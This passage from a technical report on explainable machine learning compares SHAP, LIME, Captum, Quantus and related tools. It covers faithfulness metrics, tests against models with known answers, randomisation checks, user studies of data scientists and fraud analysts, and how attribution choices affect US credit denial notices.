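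The argument about readings is convincing, and it also explains the product model, where the gradient and the Shapley values were each accurate about different removals. The argument from the eight tests is less independent than it looks, because the formula admits only tests that compare outputs of a fixed model. This excludes ROAR and any test of the model's internal workings, so the remaining tests share a standard partly because of that restriction.

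Different readings of faithfulness don't explain every disagreement. Measurement is probably part of the problem when PGI ranks random explanations above real ones, or when changing the replacement colour puts a different method first. Shanklin and colleagues allow for this, noting that the choice of replacement value can be part of the definition or part of the measurement, depending on the setting.

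### What Captum, Quantus and OpenXAI provide

Captum's two metrics are infidelity and maximum sensitivity, which is used to measure stability. The library's paper, *Captum*, presented both. The library has no built-in function for comprehensiveness or deletion curves, although tint, a library that follows Captum's conventions, includes comprehensiveness.

Captum's infidelity metric requires users to write the function that alters the input, so they make the most important choice in the test explicitly. The example in the documentation adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. Changes that small inherently favor the gradient, so an analyst comparing SHAP values should write a function that removes features instead.

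The default of ten altered inputs is small. In the product model, with the three removals equally likely, the gradient would score better than the Shapley values in about 10% of ten-draw tests and tie in another 20%, although the Shapley values score better on average. These figures assume that both explanations are tested on the same ten draws. Captum calls the perturbation function again for each explanation, so the analyst has to reset the random seed each time to keep the draws the same.

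Quantus offers a much larger collection, with more than 35 metrics, 12 of them for faithfulness, according to its page *A toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations*. The current version, 0.6.0, dates from July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *quantus* page. Quantus accepts attributions from any library, so an analyst can score SHAP, LIME and Captum results side by side. However, the model must be in PyTorch or TensorFlow, so an EBM or a random forest would have to be converted first.

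Metric names in Quantus can be confusing. Its "Sufficiency" metric measures whether inputs with similar explanations receive the same predicted label, and is unrelated to the test that keeps only the top features. Its deletion test is called "Pixel Flipping". Quantus also includes ROAD, which is related to ROAR but avoids retraining by filling in removed pixels with noisy estimates. The developers warn that the original authors have not verified Quantus's versions of their metrics.

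Quantus's infidelity metric works only on images. It blacks out square patches, four pixels wide by default, so it can't score the bank's table without changes to the code. BEExAI, another toolkit, computes infidelity by adding random noise, while Captum uses whatever perturbation the user writes. The product model shows that such differences can change which explanation scores best. For tables, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* selected two of Quantus's faithfulness metrics. One is Faithfulness Estimate, which correlates attributions with the falls in probability when features change. The correlation ignores the overall size of the attributions, and with only two features it can only be 1 or −1, so the metric suits wider tables.

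OpenXAI covers tabular data only. Agarwal and colleagues released it with eleven metrics for faithfulness, stability and fairness, where fairness means that explanations are equally good for different groups of people. The metrics include PGI and PGU, along with scores that compare an explanation with a known correct one. The package came with seven real datasets, a synthetic data generator, 16 trained models and six explanation methods built partly on Captum. SourcePulse's *OpenXAI by AI4LIFE-GROUP* entry still describes it as a benchmark with public leaderboards. Because PGI is sensitive to the number of features and the type of noise, a leaderboard position based on it is little help to a bank choosing a library for its own model.

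## Tests with a known answer or a direct intervention

When SHAP and LIME rank different features highest, ordinary data can't show which is right. Yalcin, Fan and Liu (2021), in *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification*, ran both on a random forest that identifies poisonous mushrooms. The top feature differed for 1,527 of the 3,916 poisonous mushrooms, and nothing in the dataset records which features the forest used. Analysts can instead test explanations on a model whose workings they already know, or change something inside a model and check whether the effect matches the explanation.

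### The rule in the data and the rule in the model

Many tests take the correct answer from the rule that generated the data, not from the model. Suppose an analyst generates loan records in which default depends only on debt, then adds a column for monthly repayments that almost copies debt. A model could predict default equally well from either column. If it uses repayments, an accurate explanation would name repayments but would count as wrong under the test, because the data were generated from debt. *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the main limits of synthetic benchmarks, because a model may not have learned the rule behind its training data.

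Yalcin and colleagues' own benchmark has this weakness. They generated strings of symbols from a grammar and labelled a string positive if one of the grammar's rules was used more than a set number of times to produce it. In one example the limit is two, and the string 11000000 consists of the pairs 11, 00, 00 and 00. The rule that produces 00 was used three times, so the last six symbols are the correct explanation. On random forests trained on such strings, SHAP found on average 26% more of the correct symbols than LIME in one experiment and 37% more in another.

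Both methods also did better where the forest classified better, with correlations of 0.62 for SHAP and 0.46 for LIME. Harder grammars made both classification and explanation worse, so these correlations don't prove that weak forests caused the bad explanation scores. But some explanations counted as errors could be accurate descriptions of a forest that had learned something else.

### A worked example with an EBM

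Reading the answer from the model avoids this problem, and an EBM makes it easy because its score is a sum of visible terms. Working out what SHAP should return still takes care. Suppose an EBM's average prediction is 10. For one input, the first feature's term adds 4, the second feature's subtracts 1 and their pair term adds 2, so the prediction is 15. The features are independent, and the pair term averages to zero over either feature.

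| Known features | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| First | 14 |
| Second | 9 |
| Both | 15 |

The Shapley values follow from the two orders in which the features can be revealed:

$$\phi_1=\frac{(14-10)+(15-9)}{2}=5,\qquad \phi_2=\frac{(9-10)+(15-14)}{2}=0$$

InterpretML shows terms of 4 and −1 for the two features and 2 for their pair. SHAP should give each feature its own term plus half the pair term, and it correctly gives 5 and 0. Both sets of numbers add up to 5, the prediction minus the average. An analyst who compared the SHAP values only with the single-feature terms would record two errors, although both libraries are correct.

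The EBM uses the second feature even though its attribution is zero, because the feature's own term and its half of the pair term cancel. Replacing the feature with background values would lower the average prediction from 15 to 14.

Other methods divide the pair term differently. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) compared four ways of explaining a whole model as a sum of single-feature effects and found that they represent the model's interactions differently. So even when the model is known, the correct attribution depends on the method, unless the model has no interactions.

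Even for a model without interactions, LIME's expected coefficients must be calculated separately. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that for such models LIME's coefficient for a feature depends only on that feature's own term, and that unused features get zero. The coefficient still differs from the term, because by default LIME compares the input's quartile with the other three. Suppose the pair term is gone and the first feature's term is 4 throughout the input's quartile. If the term averages zero over the data, it must average −4/3 over the other three quartiles, so LIME's coefficient is 4 + 4/3 ≈ 5.33, apart from sampling error and shrinkage. By the same reasoning, the second feature gets −1.33. LIME's coefficients have the right order and signs, but they are a third larger in magnitude than the EBM's contributions.

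### LIME and SHAP on additive models

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, ran this kind of test on a large scale. They used generalized additive models (GAMs), which like EBMs add up separate functions of the features, and neural networks with the same additive form, but did not test EBMs themselves. Before scoring SHAP, they added back the average contribution that it subtracts. Where a model contained an interaction, they compared the total for the features involved, which in the EBM example means comparing 5 with 5.

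They measured error with cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of contributions are in the same proportion and 1 when the lists are unrelated.

| Dataset | Model | LIME error | SHAP error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | GAM | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | Neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | GAM | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO home loans | GAM | 0.949 | 0.003 |
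| FICO home loans | Neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| MNIST digits | Image network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

SHAP was almost exact on the tabular data. On 2,000 synthetic formulas, its error grew with the number of features and with the number and order of the interactions, as did the error of every other method tested. Carmichael and Scheirer answer the question in their title with a nuanced "no", but their figures for SHAP on tabular data support an answer closer to "yes".

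LIME's errors are harder to interpret. Carmichael and Scheirer multiplied each LIME slope by the feature's value and treated the product as LIME's estimate of the contribution. If a GAM's term adds 4 on a flat stretch of its curve, the slope there is zero, so the product is zero and LIME would get a bad score even if its slope is correct.

A similar mismatch probably explains some of the errors of SHAPR, a version of SHAP that estimates conditional Shapley values. Its error on the Boston GAM was 0.111, about a hundred times SHAP's, which surprised the researchers. But conditional values are designed to share credit among correlated features, so on real data they shouldn't match the model's separate terms.

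*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* found a less favourable result for SHAP on logistic regression and naive Bayes, whose log-odds also split into one term per feature. Across 20 datasets, SHAP's average rank correlation with the correct scores was 0.396 for logistic regression, compared with 0.497 for LIME. On an insurance dataset, SHAP's average was −0.301.

Some of this gap may come from how the study defined a correct score. For logistic regression, it used the weight times the feature's value, whereas SHAP subtracts the feature's average from the value before multiplying. The two definitions match for the study's numeric features, which were standardised to have an average of zero, but differ for its one-hot columns. Suppose a one-hot column has a weight of 2 and contains a 1 for 90% of people. For someone with a 0, the study's correct score is 0 and the exact SHAP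 value is −1.8. For someone with a 1, the correct score is 2 and the exact SHAP value is 0.2. SHAP values could therefore be exact and still rank the columns in the wrong order by the study's definition.

Under the same definition, the correct answer depends on how the analyst scales the data. Min-max scaling puts zero at a feature's lowest value instead of its average, so the weight times the value changes even if the model's predictions don't. With this scaling, LIME's average correlation on logistic regression fell from 0.497 to 0.15, while the models' accuracy barely changed. SHAP's average correlation also barely changed, so the shift in the zero point can't fully explain LIME's drop.

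Rahnama and colleagues extended the study to 40 datasets and added linear regression. Both methods passed on linear regression and often failed on the two classifiers. SHAP's worse results on logistic regression are odd, because that model's log-odds are a linear function of the features, just like a linear regression's output. Differences between the datasets, such as the number of categorical columns, seem a more likely cause than the model's formula.

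### Simulations with neural networks

Niklas Koenen and Marvin Wright used known data rules to test methods designed for neural networks, in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*. Their simulated outcome was a sum of single-feature effects plus noise:

$$Y=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{p}\beta_j\,g(X_j)+\varepsilon$$

For numeric features, *g* was a straight line, a bent line or a function with jumps. For categories, the effects were evenly spaced from −1 to 1. Each setting used 200 networks trained on 12 features, with 1,000 test rows explained per network. The score was the Pearson correlation, across rows, between a method's attribution for a feature and the feature's true effect. Constant shifts don't affect this correlation, so two methods with different baselines can both score 1.

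Scaling mattered most for methods with a zero baseline. When Koenen and Wright standardised the numeric features, most methods that estimate contributions agreed. Without scaling, or with each feature divided by its largest absolute value, the zero-baseline methods got worse as the effects became less linear. Using each feature's mean as the baseline corrected this for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Gradient × input has no baseline to adjust, and it did poorly on curved effects in general. Plain gradients did badly throughout and sometimes had negative correlations for categorical variables.

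Category encoding had a similar effect. Label encoding, which numbers the categories 1, 2, 3 as if they had an order, made the zero-baseline methods less accurate, and a mean baseline again helped. One-hot encoding gave some of the best results, after the researchers added up the attributions of each variable's columns. This may be partly because the networks themselves fit the data better. With 12 categories per variable, they explained 48% of the variance in the outcome under one-hot encoding and 37% under label encoding. A network that has learned less of the rule will get worse scores for its explanations, even if they describe the network accurately.

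In another test, only ten of 20 features affected the outcome, and each method had to rank those ten highest. Plain gradients were nearly perfect for linear and categorical effects. Methods that compare with a single baseline did noticeably worse, even when that baseline was the mean. An important feature has an attribution near zero whenever its value is close to the baseline, but its gradient stays large. With curved effects and plenty of training data, Shapley-based methods such as DeepSHAP did best. They also beat the general-purpose SHAP method, although that method used only 50 samples, which may have worsened its results.

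Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement between methods. This fits their results, but their main score removes the shifts that baselines produce. Those shifts can still change which feature ranks first for a single applicant. The simulations also had no correlated features or interactions, and they used an R package, not Captum or SHAP.

OpenXAI's synthetic dataset, SynthGauss, consists of separate clusters with independent features, and each cluster has its own set of features that determine the label. Rahnama and colleagues report that SmoothGrad outperformed LIME and SHAP in OpenXAI's tests. That ranking may again partly reflect a difference in units, because for logistic regression OpenXAI treats the model's coefficients as the correct explanation, which favors methods that return slopes. Rahnama and colleagues also describe another set of synthetic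 benchmarks, in which SHAP was more faithful than LIME but both failed on tables with many uninformative features.

### What carries over to ordinary models

Researchers who test explanation methods on simple models usually defend these tests as a minimum requirement. Rahnama and colleagues argue that if a method can't explain a simple model, nobody should trust it on a complex one. Carmichael and Scheirer add that typical networks have more interactions than their test models, so explanation errors should be larger on those networks.

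The argument is stronger for some failures than for others. If two libraries return different Shapley values for a model with no interactions, using the same background data, something is wrong with the code or the settings, and the fault will probably affect other models too. A bad score caused by mismatched definitions doesn't imply a similar problem on other models. Failure on one additive model also doesn't imply failure on another, since LIME's error on COMPAS was 0.781 for the GAM and 0.062 for the network.

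Success on these tests carries over to other models less than failure does. If a model's features don't interact, KernelSHAP's regression fits it perfectly, and a small sample of coalitions gives the exact answer. Carmichael and Scheirer's near-zero errors therefore come from some of the easiest cases for SHAP. When features do interact, the result depends on which coalitions KernelSHAP samples and how it divides joint effects, both of which make explanations of ordinary networks disagree.

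### Planted shortcuts

When an experimenter plants a shortcut in the training data of an ordinary network, part of the correct explanation is known. For example, the experimenter can stamp a small mark on every training photograph of one class, train a network, and check whether explanations highlight the mark. The experimenter first has to confirm that the network relies on the mark, by removing it from test photographs and seeing whether the predictions change. Otherwise the test has the same flaw as a synthetic dataset, because the network may not use the feature that the explanations are expected to highlight.

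In an early example from the original LIME paper, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin picked training photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. When the resulting classifier mistook a husky for a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow.

Later tests were less encouraging. In 2022 Yilun Zhou and colleagues reassigned labels at random before planting a feature, so that a network could reach high accuracy only by using that feature. They found shortcomings in methods for both images and text. Koenen and Wright, however, cite the work as further evidence that Shapley-based methods separate important features from unimportant ones well. In the same year, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations did little to help users detect a shortcut they didn't already suspect, especially one that is hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some explanations also pointed to a shortcut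 in networks that didn't rely on it.

The baseline can also hide a planted feature, because a feature with the same value in the input and the baseline gets an attribution of zero. A fair test therefore needs a baseline in which the planted feature has a different value than in the input.

### Randomising the model or the labels

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks that don't require a known answer. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels. In both cases, the resulting network lacks what the original learned, so its explanations should differ from the original's.

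Plain gradients changed when the network's upper layers were made random. Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, still produced nearly the same picture, as did a related method called Guided Grad-CAM. Captum offers both of these methods, but they are poor choices for finding out what a network has learned. Maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input could still resemble the photograph, because these methods multiply by the input, which had not changed. Sarpong and Commey list failing such checks as a common failure mode of attribution methods.

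The edge detector that scored best on one of the deletion tests would fail the first check because it never uses the network. But passing is weak evidence. KernelSHAP and LIME work from the model's outputs, so their results will almost always change when the outputs do. Even a version of SHAP with every sign reversed would pass. The label check also needs a comparison, because retraining alone changes explanations. Training a second network on the true labels with a new random seed would show by how much.

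### Steering the features of a language model

An intervention can also test an explanation of a model's internal workings. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied SHAP to features inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The features came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of features (32,768 in this case), only a few of which are active at a time.

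The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from the features whether a film review is positive. One probe was linear and the other a small neural network.
2. Use SHAP to explain the probe's output, and average each feature's values over 2,000 reviews.
3. *Steer* GPT-2 by increasing one feature at a time, and measure the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

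Xie and Al-Moubayed then calculated two rank correlations across 116 features. The importance correlation compares the sizes of the attributions with the sizes of the steering effects, and the direction correlation compares their signed values.

| Attribution | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, neural probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, neural probe | 0.28 | −0.05 |
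| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |

SHAP's match with the effects of steering was modest for importance, but statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Its match for direction was not significant for either probe. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input agreed with one another much more closely, at 0.42 to 0.80 on the neural probe, so their agreement was a poor guide to the effects of steering.

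The importance result is also fragile. When the researchers repeated the test on ten random sets of 20 features, no correlation was significant after correction for multiple tests across all ten sets. However, the average correlation for SHAP on the linear probe was 0.26, and 20 features are too few to detect a correlation of that size reliably.

The missing match for direction says less about SHAP than it seems to. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value is

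$$\Phi_j=w_j\left(\bar{x}_j-\bar{b}_j\right)$$

Here $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average over the 2,000 reviews and $\bar{b}_j$ is its average over 100 background reviews. Both sets are random samples of the same collection, so the difference in brackets is close to zero and its sign is mostly due to chance. Increasing the feature changes the probe's output in the direction of $w_j$, so even exact SHAP values, averaged like this, would fail to predict the direction. The probe's weights, which don't have this problem, reached 0.41.

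Using SHAP values for single reviews is a fairer test. Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off features one at a time in 100 reviews and compared the effects with each review's own SHAP values. Among active features, the average correlation for direction was positive but very weak, at 0.14 with the linear probe and 0.09 with the neural one.

SHAP explained the probe, but the researchers measured the effects on GPT-2. A probe can rely on a feature that GPT-2 hardly uses when it chooses between "wonderful" and "awful", and an accurate explanation of the probe would then fail the test. The experiment therefore tests how well the probe and SHAP together identify the features GPT-2 uses.

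Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited reviews so that they knew what had caused the change in sentiment. They scored each method by how often it ranked a feature changed by the edit above an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5. SHAP scored 0.79 when they added a phrase such as "it was wonderful", but 0.52 when they deleted a review's only sentiment word. They suggest that deletions score lower because they spread small changes over many features. SHAP's reference point may also contribute. Most of these features are inactive in most reviews, so a feature that a deletion switches off returns close to its background average, where SHAP gives it almost no attribution.

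## Studies of people who use explanations

Studies of users measure things like which explanation people prefer, how much they trust it, whether they understand it and whether it improves their decisions. They don't measure whether the explanation is faithful to the model, which an analyst can test without users. People can prefer an explanation that misdescribes the model, or misread a faithful one by mistaking a SHAP value for a probability.

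### How data scientists handle conflicting explanations

Before designing their six measures of agreement, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two of them almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreement between methods. These figures don't describe data scientists in general, because the researchers recruited through the companies' explainable machine learning groups and related mailing lists, and all 25 already used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work.

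The interviewees typically looked at the top five to ten features. Most considered two explanations to disagree if they had different top features (21 people), opposite signs (19) or a different order among the top features (18). Almost all (24) thought that the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. That is sensible for SHAP values and LIME coefficients, but too cautious for KernelSHAP values from SHAP and Captum, which should match if the analyst uses equivalent settings.

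One interviewee described two explanations of the same loan denial by the same model. The interviewee would trust the prediction if the explanation showed a bankruptcy counting towards denial, but not if it showed the bankruptcy counting against denial. A fault in the second explanation could therefore have led this person to distrust a sound model.

Krishna and colleagues then ran an online study to find out how people choose between conflicting explanations. It had 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Of the 25, 12 had also taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of bar charts. Each pair explained one prediction by the COMPAS neural network, using two of the six methods from the researchers' model experiments. Participants rated how much the charts agreed and, if they saw any disagreement, said which they would rely on.

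Participants judged that the two charts mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of responses. This doesn't show how common disagreement is, because the researchers picked the cases. They also give conflicting accounts of how they picked them. The main text says they chose cases with high disagreement, but an appendix says they chose the case with the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods, which would mean the closest agreement.

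Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in only 7%. They answered "it depends" 38% of the time. Their reasons for choosing one method over another fell into three main groups:

- One method had a better theory or a newer paper (33%).
- One explanation was a better match for their intuition (32%).
- LIME and SHAP are better suited to tabular data (23%).

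None of these reasons is evidence that an explanation is faithful to the network. Several of the methods have theorems behind them, so the appeal to theory is weak. Intuition is riskier because, if a model relies on race, a user who expects a sensible model may reject a faithful explanation that shows this in favour of one that hides it.

The participants had little other information, however. They could read about the methods but couldn't run the network, and some asked for the defendant's feature values and the model's final output. The instructions also told them to read a large positive bar as a large contribution to the prediction, which is wrong for plain gradients and SmoothGrad because they give rates of change. The study therefore measures which explanations participants preferred under these conditions, not how well they could pick the more faithful one.

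One participant who answered "it depends" probably gave the best reply. They would choose based on whether they wanted to compare the individual with a baseline or understand the model's behaviour close to the input.

The researchers also asked whether participants had encountered disagreements in their own work, and 14 of the 19 who answered had. Seven of those 14 relied on personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method or the package with the best documentation. Five had no clear way to resolve the disagreements, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of respondents used ad hoc rules or were unsure, but this is only 12 of 14 people.

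### Misreading SHAP and InterpretML

People can also go wrong when they have only one explanation. Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists used the SHAP package and InterpretML's additive models in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They first watched 11 people at a large technology company explore a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Six used InterpretML and five used SHAP.

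The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the dataset, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. The model then predicted a sharp jump in income at 38. The researchers also put the same education information in two columns, and split federal employees into three job categories with different names but the same meaning.

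Participants got credit for noticing a problem if they expressed any confusion or suspicion about it. Even so, only four of the 11 noticed the false ages, three noticed the duplicate education column and one noticed the duplicate job categories. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One looked at the jump at age 38 and concluded, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

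The explanation showed that the model had learned to treat 38 as a special age. The participant took this accurate description of a faulty model as evidence that the model was sound, so a more faithful explanation would not have helped.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Each saw charts from either SHAP or InterpretML. About half, chosen at random, saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important.

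Participants who saw the false charts were less confident than the other group that the model was reasonable, but about equally confident that the explanations were. Both groups had the same model, so participants blamed it for an error that the researchers had put in the explanation. The groups didn't differ detectably in their willingness to deploy the model, and about two-thirds of all participants rated it as more ready than not.

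Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe the scale used in the explanations of single predictions, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. Many thought the scores on the charts were the model's predictions or the correct answers in the data. Some expected the tools to check automatically for social bias, which neither tool did. Participants with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

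InterpretML users answered more questions about the charts correctly than SHAP users and found the task less demanding. The charts had different designs and described different models, so this result doesn't show that additive contributions are easier to understand than Shapley values. The researchers found SHAP too slow to run on InterpretML's model, so they used it to explain a separate set of boosted trees. Three of InterpretML's creators co-wrote the paper, although the team registered its main comparisons before analysing the data.

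### Do explanations improve decisions?

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on people doing their normal job. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed real payments to an online retailer and decided whether to accept or decline each one. The model was a variant of a random forest. The researchers used only payments the model was uncertain about, since these are the ones analysts review in practice. Half of the payments were fraudulent.

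The experiment had three stages. The analysts first saw only the payment data. The second stage added the model's risk score, and the third added an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a package for explaining tree-based models. Every explanation listed six features in the same visual format.

| Information shown | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
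| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 s |

The analysts were most accurate when they saw only the data. Adding the model's score made them about 25% faster, but their accuracy fell to little better than chance. With explanations as well, they were still faster than with data alone and recovered some of the lost accuracy, but this gain of 6 to 9 percentage points was not statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues had planned the sample to detect differences of about 15 points, so the study could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

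The speed gain is also uncertain. All three analysts went through the stages in the same order, so practice could account for some of it. The model's scores were inconclusive for every payment in the test, so they contained little useful information. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of such a score might not help anyone spot fraud.

The explainers often selected different features to explain the same payment. LIME and SHAP shared 41% of their six features on average, or about two and a half, so an analyst would have seen mostly different features in each. TreeInterpreter shared 53% with SHAP but only 23.5% with LIME. The explainers still agreed far more than chance, since two random lists of six from the 111 available features would share about 5%.

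LIME's lists varied little between payments. The most common feature appeared in 89.7% of the lists, which included only 34 different features in total, compared with 89 for SHAP. One possible cause is the lime package's wide default kernel.

The analysts' opinions of the three explainers were a poor guide to their accuracy with each. They gave TreeInterpreter the most positive ratings but were least accurate with it. They rated LIME significantly worse than the other two for helping them decide quickly, but were slightly more accurate with it than with TreeInterpreter. The differences in accuracy were too small to rank the explainers, but they do not support choosing one by its ratings.

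Other studies of SHAP have had mixed results. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) cites one experiment in which SHAP improved people's decisions and trust in a sales-forecasting task, and another in which it had no significant effect on trust or behaviour in an income-prediction task. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey that found inconsistent results across user studies for trust, usability, understanding and task performance. Tasks, users and displays vary between studies, so there may be no single effect.

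More trust isn't necessarily an improvement. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent. When the AI was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. The paper recommends making users actively check the AI's advice, for instance by asking them why it might be wrong. A conflict between SHAP and LIME could prompt the same kind of check, but none of these experiments tested that.

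Research on newer ways to present explanations has a similar gap. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (November 2026) compares charts from several explanation methods with the same charts plus text from an AI model that can read images. It uses seven examples based on real applications and measures how well people feel they understand the charts and how much they trust the decisions. Fluent text could raise both scores even if the chart misrepresented the model. Participants also don't have to choose between conflicting explanations.

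### Reasons for refusing credit

Disagreement between explanations has legal consequences when a US lender rejects a loan application. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must give the applicant the *principal reasons* for the decision in an *adverse action notice*. Regulation B, which implements the act, discourages lists of more than four reasons. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not omit a principal reason.

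This duty remains despite recent rule changes. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated that the duty applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms. The bureau also reminded lenders to check the accuracy of any method they use to approximate a model's reasons. It withdrew the circular in 2025, along with a related one from 2023. In April 2026 it also removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be discriminatory because of its results. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the 2026 rule kept both the notice requirement and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

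The notices are meant to discourage discrimination, help applicants understand where they fell short and let them correct errors. A lender that ran several explainers and chose the explanation that suited it best could defeat all three purposes. For example, it could report a harmless reason when a protected characteristic had driven the decision.

Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method for finding the principal reasons for a denial. Its official interpretation gives two example methods, one comparing the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark and the other with all applicants. In SHAP's terms, these are two choices of background data, so they could produce different reasons for the same denial.

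#### A bank's proposed procedure

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing these notices. The procedure first groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors. It then calculates Shapley values for the factors, in log-odds, using a single approved profile as the baseline. The factors that contribute most to the denial become the stated reasons.

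The choice of approved profile is open. The Wells Fargo researchers discuss several options, but their example uses a strong applicant at the favourable 75th percentile for every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because applicants should learn from the notice what they lacked to qualify.

Suppose that, compared with a barely approved applicant, an applicant's debt adds 1.5 to the log-odds of default and a short credit history adds 0.5. Compared with a very strong applicant, debt might add 2.0 and credit history 2.5. The notice would then list credit history first, even though barely approved applicants have histories almost as short.

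The other choice is how to treat factors that act together. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
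| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would improve the score more. If the credit-use figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can omit important factors. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger the same penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would leave out both. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the law support a baseline near the approval threshold but don't settle how to divide joint effects. The bank can therefore calculate its Shapley values correctly and still need a separate argument that the largest ones are the principal reasons.

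#### FinRegLab's test of explanation tools

FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research organisation, worked with two Stanford professors to test explanation tools on lending models. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) compared tools from seven companies with open-source ones, including SHAP and LIME. The researchers trained models on real US credit records from 2009 to 2017, ranging from logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features. For the part on denial notices, the tools had to identify the main reasons for rejecting 3,000 applicants.

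Two tests measured faithfulness. The first checked whether the model also rejected other applicants who were similar on the features a tool had named. The second checked whether improving the named features lowered the predicted risk more than improving random or closely correlated features did.

These tests can give different results when features are correlated. If a tool identifies a feature that the model doesn't use but that is closely correlated with one it does, the tool will probably pass the first test and fail the second.

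Some tools did well on both simple and complex models, while others did no better than picking features at random. All the successful tools used a version of SHAP and selected the features with the largest *positive* values, which pushed the prediction furthest towards default. The less successful tools either used a version of LIME or ranked SHAP values by *absolute* size, and they did well on simple models but poorly on complex ones.

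Ranking features by the absolute size of their attributions is a poor way to explain a denial, because the top feature, such as a high income, may have counted in the applicant's favour. Two tools with identical SHAP values can therefore produce different notices if they select features differently, and one notice can be clearly wrong. Some of the differences between tools in this study come from how they selected features rather than how they calculated attributions.

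The successful tools identified many of the same features and few of those identified by the unsuccessful tools. The successful tools disagreed more on complex models, but much of the disagreement disappeared when the researchers grouped related features. For example, one tool might identify mortgage payments 30 days late and another might identify payments 90 days late, although both indicate mortgage delinquency.

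Good scores on these tests didn't make the explanations useful as advice. Blattner and colleagues also asked whether the tools could show a rejected applicant a realistic way to get approved within a year. For complex models, approval usually required changing many features or making unrealistically large changes, because the models relied on many features and each had only a small effect. An applicant could therefore fix every problem listed in an accurate notice and still be rejected.

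The true principal reasons were unknown, so the results show only which tools did better than others or than random choices. The data provider also hid the names of some features, so the researchers could not test how lenders turn a tool's output into the wording on a notice. That step can hide disagreements between tools, because 30-day and 90-day delinquencies may become the same stated reason. It can also leave out much of what the model used, since a notice has only about four reasons to cover hundreds of features.

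## How to run and report a comparison

An analyst comparing these libraries has to make many small choices, and most of them can change which features rank highest. It is best to make them before running any explainer, because otherwise the analyst may keep adjusting settings until the rankings look right. In the procedure below, the bank's model is a PyTorch network with 12 features.

### The procedure

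1. State the question in one sentence, such as "Which features account for the gap between this applicant's score and the scores of approved applicants?" The question determines the background data and rules out some methods. A plain gradient can't answer this one.
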